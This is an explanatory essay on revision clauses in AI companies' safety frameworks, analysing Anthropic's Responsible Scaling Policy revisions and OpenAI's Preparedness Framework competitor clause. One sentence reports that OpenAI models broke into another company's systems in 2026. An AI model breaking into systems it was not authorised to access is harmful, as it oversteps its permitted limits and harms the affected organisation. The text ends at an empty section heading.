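# Revision clauses in AI companies' safety commitments: what "we may update these commitments at any time" does to a promise

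## What a revision clause is and what it changes

AI companies publish safety pledges, such as promises to test a model before releasing it, protect it from theft, or stop work if a danger proves unmanageable. Many of these pledges include a revision clause, which lets the company change them later. The clause sets out who may change the pledge, for what reasons, and with how much warning. A pledge can be worth a great deal or almost nothing depending on these terms.

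The most detailed pledges are safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a company finds, measures and limits severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Amazon, for example, sets one at the point where a model could guide a non-expert to produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and promises not to deploy a model that reaches it until appropriate safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, traces the approach partly to nuclear energy, finance and national security, where practitioners separate manageable risks from those that need exceptional precautions.

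The first safety framework appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. Companies write these frameworks for themselves, yet much depends on them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and described the companies' voluntary commitments as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems, but the weakest of the six in institutional design. Rost stresses that this is one analyst's rating, but it explains why the wording of an update clause matters.

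### The parts of a clause

A revision clause can specify who may change the text, on what grounds, by what procedure and with what notice, and whether a change applies to models the company has already built or tested. METR quotes the update provisions of all twelve frameworks, and the table shows what the quoted text specifies on two of these points. Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have since replaced the versions METR quoted.

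| Company | Who has a say over a change | What the clause promises about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two senior officers propose, the board approves, and the company consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some directors | New text public before it takes effect, with a changelog |
| OpenAI | An internal safety group reviews and recommends | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review | Nothing |
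| Magic | The board approves, with input from outside advisers | Nothing |
| G42 | A governance board proposes, an executive committee approves | Nothing |
| Microsoft | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews | Public "where appropriate" |
| Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI | Nobody named | Nothing, except that xAI intends to publish updates |

Half of the companies named no one who would have to agree to a change. Only Anthropic promised to publish a new version before it took effect.

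The clauses give similar grounds for revision. Companies expect to revise their commitments because models and the science of testing them are improving. Few companies rule out revising for other reasons. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, comes closest. It expects to raise its threshold, which would let more capable models go without extra safeguards, if public evidence emerges that such models can spread without significant catastrophic risk. By contrast, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, commits to writing a more advanced threshold with stricter safeguards once a model reaches an existing one.

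Some of the rules for revising frameworks now come from outside the companies. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes alongside the frameworks, requires signatories to include a changelog with every update that describes how and why the framework changed. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming the update.

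None of the twelve quoted clauses specifies whether a revision applies to models tested before it. Suppose a company tests a model in March, finds it above a threshold, and raises the threshold in April. The model may need no extra safeguards under the April text, but it does need them under the text in force when it was tested. A company that has not specified which text applies can choose the one it prefers when it has a finished model to sell.

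### Five forms

The loosest form is the bare reservation, which lets a company change its text at any time and for any reason. No AI company appears to use the exact sentence "we may update these commitments at any time", and none of the clauses that METR quotes contains it. The closest wording comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) writes "We may change our approach over time", citing the experience and insight it expects to gain. It names no approver, notice period or changelog. In a draft of February 2025, xAI (2025) had planned an updated version "within three months". In the version of 20 August 2025, it instead planned to "continuously review and adjust" the text (xAI, 2025). It kept those words in December and added that the framework complied with California's new law on frontier AI (xAI, 2025).

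A "living document" statement differs from a bare reservation of the right to make changes mainly in tone. The company says that the text will change and roughly why, but not who decides. Amazon calls its framework "a living document" that it will update as model capabilities and the science of evaluation advance, and commits to revisiting it at least once a year. NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) promises a framework "regularly reviewed and updated" in light of new findings, emerging threats and advances in the industry. The phrase suggests that new knowledge will drive the changes, but policy can also drive them. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a risk management framework from the US standards agency, is also called a living document. In July 2025 the White House gave the agency the task of removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion,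 and to climate change.

A procedural clause constrains the company slightly by fixing the steps that a change must go through. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) provides for "an explicit discussion" of improvements at least every twelve months, review of each update by the Chief Responsible AI Officer before adoption, and publication of all material revisions within 30 days of adoption. Microsoft also acknowledges that scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements", so the procedure covers loosening the requirements as well as tightening them. These requirements include a promise to pause development and deployment if the company meets a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

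Microsoft has already revised this clause. In the older wording that METR quotes, the discussion took place every six months and the company would publish updates when it adopted them, "where appropriate". The new wording requires the discussion only half as often, but it also requires Microsoft to publish material changes. Microsoft's changelog describes the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is accurate, but readers have to find the old text to learn whether the discussions became more or less frequent.

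A competitor-contingent clause makes a safety duty depend on what rival developers do. Under OpenAI's clause, the company may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A duty already in force can therefore weaken because of one rival's conduct, which gives the least careful developer some influence over everyone else's standard. A clause can instead delay a duty until every rival has joined. *AI companies' commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company to take alone, with companies promising to take them "if they get assurance that all other frontier labs will too".

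The remaining form of revision clause ends the pledge when a law takes effect. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) records that companies intended to keep their commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is sensible enough, since such a law would make the promise redundant, but the word "substantially" could let a narrow law replace a wider promise.

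### Four ways a pledge can bind

A revision clause matters only where a company has committed to something. The same post, *AI companies' commitments*, asks laboratories to keep their plans distinct from their binding commitments, and much of the text in frameworks describes plans. For example, xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if continuing to run it would materially and unjustifiably raise a risk, so it could leave the system running without revising the framework. Where a company has written "will", four kinds of force can hold it to the text, and a revision clause affects each of them differently.

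A pledge is legally binding if a court or regulator can enforce it when someone entitled to complain does so. A broad revision clause can prevent this, because a promise that leaves the speaker free not to perform is what lawyers call an illusory promise, and it creates no contract. A regulator with power over published policies may still hold a company to the current version while it is in effect.

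Internal rules bind a company through approvals, audits and staff objections. Microsoft subjects its framework to independent internal audit and board oversight, and lets employees raise concerns about it anonymously. How much such rules restrain people depends on whether those people can also rewrite them. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's policy, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updates, supervised by the Chief AI Officer. These two officers also assign a model its risk level and decide whether to approve it for deployment. The board provides oversight, but the officers whose decisions the framework restrains are also in charge of revising it.

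Reputation holds a company to its word when customers, employees, investors or officials would think worse of it for going back on a promise. Somebody has to notice, though, and small edits are easy to miss. In the first version of its framework, as METR quotes it, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and could not be mitigated, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". In the second version, Meta wrote "we will implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The table may still contain the duty to stop, but the deletion changes the most consequential sentence in the document, and a reader would find it only by comparing the two versions.

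Finally, a company can restrain itself through arrangements that are hard to undo. For models that pose critical risks, Microsoft expects to need "physical bandwidth limitations" between the machines that hold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the outside world. A narrow enough connection prevents anyone from copying the weights out quickly, whatever the current policy is, and removing it takes engineering work as well as a policy edit. A company can also give an outside body a vote that management cannot easily take back. Such arrangements are rare in the frameworks, perhaps because they also make honest corrections harder.

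### The case for revisable text and the case against

A company that permanently fixed its safety rules in 2023 would have based them on that year's tests and guesses about where danger lay. Some of those guesses were bound to be wrong, and a wrong rule can do harm by directing scarce effort to a minor risk while a larger one goes unattended. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the lead developer of Anthropic's rewritten framework defends the rewrite partly because some of the old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts". A revision clause can also encourage candour, because companies that can never amend a promise will tend to promise very little.

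But a revision clause can defeat the purpose of promising in advance. A safety pledge constrains a company only when keeping it is against the company's interests, for instance when a finished model fails a test and a rival is about to release. If the company can amend the pledge at that moment, the pledge may never have restrained it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. It describes the company's presentation as misleading in practice, because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the author did not expect one.

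Both arguments seem right, and the problem is hard because they apply at the same time. Staff first examine a rule closely and find its real faults when it begins to cost the company money. An outsider who sees the rule relaxed at that point cannot tell from the timing whether the company learned something or gave in to financial pressure. A stated reason helps if the outsider can check it, so Magic's reference to public evidence is more useful than a general appeal to evolving science.

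### When a company keeps a costly pledge

A simple model makes the pressures easier to compare. Let G be what the company would gain by dropping the pledge, L the expected legal cost of dropping it, R the loss of reputation if people notice, p the chance that they do notice, and I the internal cost, such as resignations or a fight with the board. The company keeps the pledge while

G < L + pR + I.

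In an invented example, G = 100, L = 0, R = 200 and I = 20. If the chance of notice, p, is 0.3, the company expects to lose 0 + 60 + 20 = 80 by dropping the pledge and to gain 100, so it drops it. If a public changelog makes notice certain, the loss rises to 0 + 200 + 20 = 220 and the company keeps the pledge, even though the law and its motives haven't changed. The turning point is p = 0.4, where the expected loss of 0 + 80 + 20 equals the gain of 100.

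Each part of a revision clause acts on one of these terms. A broad reservation tends to lower L, because it weakens the claim that anyone had a right to the old text. Board approval and outside advice raise I. A "living document" label may lower R, since readers who expect changes are less shocked by one. Notice and changelogs raise p by an amount that depends on their quality. For example, an entry that gives a new cadence without the old one leaves p below 1. Timing also matters, because a company allowed to publish a change up to 30 days after adopting it could relax a safeguard and release a model before any outsider could object.

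The terms also change for reasons unrelated to the clause. If several rivals have already abandoned the same pledge, the public may hardly blame another company for doing so. If R falls from 200 to 60, the company drops the pledge even when notice is certain, because it would lose 80 and gain 100.

The model is a simplification that treats the company as a single calculating decision-maker, and it predicts when a pledge will survive, not whether it should. The gain from dropping a pledge, G, will look smaller to a company that believes the pledge prevents a disaster and larger to one that has come to think it counterproductive. G can also change over time. A promise to halt development requires nothing of the company while every AI model is far below the threshold, so the company may keep it for years without being tested. When an AI model does cross the threshold, G may jump to 250, and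 the company would then drop even the pledge with the perfect changelog, because 250 exceeds that pledge's 220. Only a larger L or I, or arrangements that the company cannot quickly undo, could keep the pledge in place at that point.

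## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: a pause promise withdrawn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of the safety frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. By July 2026 it had revised the text eight times. The fourth revision removed the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop training when safeguards fell behind.

### The promise of 2023

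Anthropic (2023) organised the first version around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to protect its weights against theft by criminals and make theft expensive even for states. It could release the model only if experts attacked the safeguards and failed to extract anything seriously dangerous.

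Under this scheme, the company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to comply. It also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The eight governance measures in the July 2026 policy include no such pledge.

To decide when to pause, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power, and at least every three months. It set the tests to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before the dangerous level. A model that only just passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still be at two thirds of that level.

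If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate the result. If the test proved too cautious, the company could replace it with a better one, but had to update the policy through the formal process before resuming training. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place. If a model had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

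The board of directors had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Changes had to appear in the document before they took effect. Anthropic expected most of them to be incremental, such as a new level or a modified test.

Anthropic also said it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency". A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, would have to be scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would have to help to stop it. Anthropic would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival would hardly count as such an emergency. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic also ruled out using its rivals' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because that would invite a "race to the bottom".

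### Revisions before the deadline

The first revision followed a year in which Anthropic had missed some of its own requirements. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls on its page of policy updates, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests in one area that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. Version 2.0, of October 2024, then extended the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a general duty to make informal estimates. Anthropic explained that the short interval had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. That explanation is believable, but the company still lowered a standard after missing it.

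Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, removed a more important duty. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, and the tests for it, before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would know the next danger threshold before approaching it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records in its changelog the decision "not to maintain" this commitment, on the ground that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold beyond ASL-3, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. But it no longer had to finish the ASL-4 tests first, and 52 days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections.

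A reader could easily miss the change. On its updates page, Anthropic describes version 2.1 as minor clarifications and mentions the new threshold and the new promise, but leaves out the promise it dropped.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. Until then, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic's reason was that the ASL-3 weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the safeguards for everyone than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

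Outsiders can examine that argument and may well accept it, but given the timing, they can't rule out that the company was struggling to meet the old standard.

The central promise stayed in place throughout these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the sentence.

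### Version 3.0 and after

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's next threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, once AI systems can do the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no one, including hostile states and its own chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require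 security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a think tank. Anthropic's own plan for that moment is to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse its internal AI development, test its models for bad tendencies and publish the findings. The company could do all of this and still fall short of its own recommendation, and the policy would not require it to pause development.

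In exchange, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its view of the total danger from its models and explaining why the benefits justify it. It also sets public goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls these goals "not hard commitments", but says it will "strive to avoid" lowering one merely because it cannot reach it. Readers will therefore learn more about the risks from Anthropic's models than under the old policy, but the company has promised less about what it will do if those risks are high.

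Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July 2026, which added some safeguards and weakened others. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the LTBT the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose when it had redacted a report, but guaranteed access to the unredacted text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

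Version 3.3 is harder to classify as stricter or looser. In its summary, Anthropic says it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the February wording, a model crossed this threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make a weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the later wording, the model must be able to replace the scarce specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19. The test of ability looks harder to meet and the test of damage easier. Neither change appears in the summary, although Anthropic does publish a marked-up comparison with the previous version.

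### Can Anthropic change the policy at any time?

In 2025 a journalist suggested that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, and Anthropic answered that it had a defined process for making changes. Under version 3.4, a change must still be proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and approved by the board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic records the change in a changelog and publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect.

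The answer is accurate but incomplete. No executive can rewrite the policy alone, and no one following the clause can do it secretly. But the clause contains no waiting period. Since version 3.0 it has allowed a change to be published on the day it is made, whereas the 2023 text required updates to be published before they were implemented. The clause also doesn't limit the grounds for a change or prevent one from applying to a model already being tested. If the officers and directors agree, they can change any promise in the document on any day, which is close to what the journalist suggested.

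The people who could refuse are few:

- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decline to propose a change. They are also the people who approve Risk Reports and decide whether they are adequate, so they hold the pen on the rules that restrain them.
- The board can vote a proposal down. This is the only outright veto in the clause.
- The LTBT can object, and the board can proceed anyway. Its influence is indirect, through its power to elect some of the directors.
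- Employees can report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Once the board has changed a rule, however, conduct that the old rule forbade is no longer a breach.

The LTBT has more power when Anthropic wants to proceed largely because its models add little to the danger that other companies already create. In that case, both the LTBT and the board must approve the Risk Report, which gives the LTBT a veto when a company under competitive pressure would most want to go ahead. But the board can amend the policy after only consulting the LTBT. Unless Anthropic has also secured this veto in its corporate charter or another document, the directors could remove it before the LTBT could use it.

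### The three remaining commitments about rivals

Version 3.0 did not abolish every duty to delay. Appendix A contains three competitor-contingent clauses, which Anthropic calls "necessarily high-level and limited".

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | What Anthropic has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead | Whether the model qualifies, how clear the evidence is, how soon is "soon", how large a lead is "significant" |
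| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can | Who counts as a competitor, how good each argument is, how its own safeguards compare |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | How much better the safeguard is, what it would cost, how much effort is enough |

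The two clauses that can force a delay leave many situations uncovered. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from a highly capable model, and one rival has excellent safeguards while the other has almost none. The first clause does not apply because Anthropic is not in the lead, and the second does not apply because not all of its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic would not have to delay, however weak its own safeguards were. If the rival with almost no safeguards went bankrupt, the second clause would apply, and Anthropic would have to match the remaining rival's safeguards or delay.

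Anthropic left this gap deliberately, because it believes that stopping alone could do harm in a race against a careless rival. As a result, the promise does not apply in the conditions that many people expect to arise.

The clauses also reverse the default under uncertainty. Under the 2023 policy, an alarming test result meant a pause while the company investigated. Now Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether a scenario applies. Because rivals keep their capabilities and safeguards confidential, Anthropic will often lack that evidence and so have no duty to delay.

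Both delaying clauses also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic reworded in April and again in July 2026. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include the automation of research. This second test requires the company to see or expect progress at double the fastest sustained rate it has observed without much help from AI, which means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, threefold from more hardware and threefold from better methods, so doubling the pace means 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year.

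The July revision also specified that the threshold is crossed only if the overall rate of progress rises, even if AI is responsible for much of that progress. If progress would have slowed to threefold growth a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold, the threshold remains uncrossed. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply stay steady. The definition may be right for that purpose, but refining it also changes when Anthropic's duties to delay begin, and a reader who checked only Appendix A for changes would miss this.

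### Was Anthropic right to withdraw the promise?

The main argument for version 3.0 is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic fears that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

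Whether a pause by one careful developer lowers total risk depends on how strongly its rivals respond, and Anthropic gives no estimate of this in the policy. In an invented example, a careful developer contributes 1 unit of risk and two careless rivals contribute 4 each, for a total of 9. If the careful developer stops and the rivals, without its example and research, become more dangerous and contribute 5 each, the total rises to 10. If they rise only to 4.2 each, the total falls to 8.4. Anthropic's reasoning shows that an unconditional pause could backfire, but not that it would. The outcome may also depend on whether a public pause by a leading company moves governments to act.

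Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on the damage that rigid rules had done to safety work inside the company. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic said the three-month testing interval had crowded out better tests, and its staff found that fixed lists of controls for future models became outdated. But these problems justify longer intervals and more flexible lists, a good deal of which version 2.0 had already provided, more than they justify removing the duty to stop. Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could no longer measure its research threshold with confidence supports Karnofsky more strongly. If nobody can tell where a threshold is, a duty to pause there will either stop a company needlessly or tempt it to argue that the threshold is further away.

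He also pointed out, correctly, that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its testing rules "can and likely will be amended over time", and that updates would include "course corrections" to existing levels. By version 2.0 it had added a footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The board's approval of version 3.0 therefore looks like an ordinary use of a power the company had disclosed.

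Critics reply that staff and outsiders had been led to treat the promise as unconditional, and Anthropic's own publications support them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. It did not single out the right of revision in the same way. The 2023 policy also contained a specific emergency exception that involved consulting governments and making a public case. Readers could naturally have concluded that only such an emergency would bring a "substantial loosening". Anthropic then loosened the policy substantially through the ordinary procedure, in anticipation of a race that it said had not yet reached the dangerous stage.

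Karnofsky's argument shows that Anthropic's own rules allowed the change, but it doesn't address the critics' point that people who relied on the promise, perhaps in choosing an employer or in deciding how urgently to regulate, had good reason to think it firmer than it was. The critics seem right about that, and a company that advertises a commitment as its most notable one should expect people to remember the commitment better than the procedure for amending it. This doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept a promise it had come to think harmful. But it could have honoured more of the expectation it had created by giving long notice of the change, or by keeping the pause promise until a stated event occurred among its rivals.

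### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic paused for a while anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay in September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development across the industry. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the embedded evaluators whatever others did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment.

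On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, announcing that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported it as a "Part Two" to the September essay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic intends to use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision; the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

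Nothing in version 3.4 required this. Appendix A could impose a duty to delay only if Anthropic had a highly capable model, and it is unclear whether the company was near one in November. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had just reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the acceleration to AI. This closely resembles the policy's test of doubled progress. However, the test covers AI capabilities as a whole, and its baseline is the fastest sustained progress made without much help from AI, which may differ from the pace a year earlier. Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

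Crossing a threshold would not have been enough to require the delay. One delaying clause also needed clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, which is ruled out by Amodei's view, reported by WPXI, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other needed strong evidence that every competitor that could soon catch up had contained its risks, and Amodei was calling for legislation because he thought voluntary caution insufficient. The delay fits best under the sentence added in version 3.1, in which Anthropic keeps the freedom to take cautionary action it is not obliged to take. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accordingly titles one section "Voluntary Actions Taken by Anthropic Towards These Principles".

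The delay is some evidence of good faith. Anthropic gave up six weeks, a substantial part of a lead measured in months, eleven days after its stock-market debut, when a new public company might be expected to reassure investors about growth. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading cannot show why investors bought, but it does not support the idea that a company's shares always fall when it acts cautiously.

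The delay is much weaker evidence that the old promise is unnecessary, because in November the company's leaders wanted to wait. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite a near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that sometimes events force its decision in ways that are not obvious. An outsider cannot tell from a single voluntary delay which of these to expect next time.

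Anthropic had delayed an earlier release while the old policy was in force. In February 2025, safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that he held back the release for further tests, although rivals were about to launch their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. That delay was far shorter, but if the tests had shown that the model had reached ASL-3, the policy would have required stronger safeguards or a stopgap, such as weakening the model or postponing it further.

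The 2026 delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, and Amodei has announced no test that the company must pass by January. He could end the delay early, and the policy would not require a board vote or a changelog entry, because the delay was never part of the policy. Embedded evaluators might make such a decision easier for outsiders to see, but they too were pledged in an essay, and the policy's rules on changes do not protect that pledge unless Anthropic adds it to the policy.

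Amodei appears to want a firmer rule for the industry as a whole. He proposes, among other laws, one that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic promised something close to this on its own in 2023, and asking for it by law is consistent with the argument that no company can safely bear such a duty alone. Until such a law passes, his assurance about Anthropic is that it believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That assurance depends on what the company believes, whereas in 2023 a test result was enough to require a pause.

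## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: a promise that depends on rivals

OpenAI published its safety framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was labelled "a living document", and OpenAI (2025) repeated the phrase in a progress report for the Paris AI summit. The second version, of April 2025, added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival.

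In 2026 an OpenAI model reached the framework's highest threshold, and other OpenAI models broke into another company's systems. There is now some evidence of how OpenAI behaves when its rules become burdensome.

### What the framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

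OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI must also "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The word "specified" weakens this requirement, because the duty to halt ends once OpenAI has written a standard. OpenAI must still have sufficient safeguards, but the framework gives detailed examples only for High models.

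The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without its advice. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process, with no notice period. OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year but doesn't promise to publish the outcome, so an outsider cannot tell whether the review due by April 2026 took place.

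### The competitor clause, condition by condition

When OpenAI announced the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on that sentence. The framework itself sets several conditions for an adjustment, but it is also broader than the announcement because it can cover a model that a rival has developed but not yet released.

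OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has such a model and lacks comparable safeguards. The clause names no special decision-maker, so presumably the Safety Advisory Group would recommend and the chief executive would decide. OpenAI could test a public model itself, but it couldn't see most of the rival's monitoring or its protection against theft. Even capability is hard to compare. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared industry yardstick. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders could check OpenAI's finding only if it published its evidence about the rival, which the clause doesn't clearly require.

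OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI makes this forecast itself and would benefit from a favourable answer, and the framework puts no number on "meaningfully". The answer also depends on how much risk already exists. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster was 1 per cent before the rival's release and 3 per cent after it, and OpenAI's adjustment would raise it to 3.1 per cent. That increase looks minor beside the risk the rival has already created, and it would look even smaller if the rival had been more reckless. If OpenAI published its forecast, outsiders could dispute it but could hardly verify it.

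The duty to acknowledge the adjustment publicly is the easiest to check, but the framework sets no deadline for the announcement and doesn't require OpenAI to name the rival or the safeguard it has weakened. In its April 2025 post, OpenAI said it would "first" confirm the facts and make the acknowledgement, which suggests that the public would be told before the change, but the clause itself doesn't include the word "first".

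Finally, OpenAI's safeguards must remain "more protective" than the rival's, and the company must share information showing that they are. This would give outsiders at least some evidence, but they would still have to compare different kinds of safeguard, such as one company's filters with another's identity checks, while knowing little about the rival's. The clause also sets no minimum margin, so if the rival had no safeguards, OpenAI could meet this condition with poor ones.

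These conditions apply only if OpenAI uses the clause, and it could respond to a rival without doing so. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether any release's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds. A careless rival can therefore influence an ordinary release decision, and OpenAI need not announce that it did. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework through the usual procedure, which has fewer conditions than the competitor clause.

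### How one adjustment can lead to another

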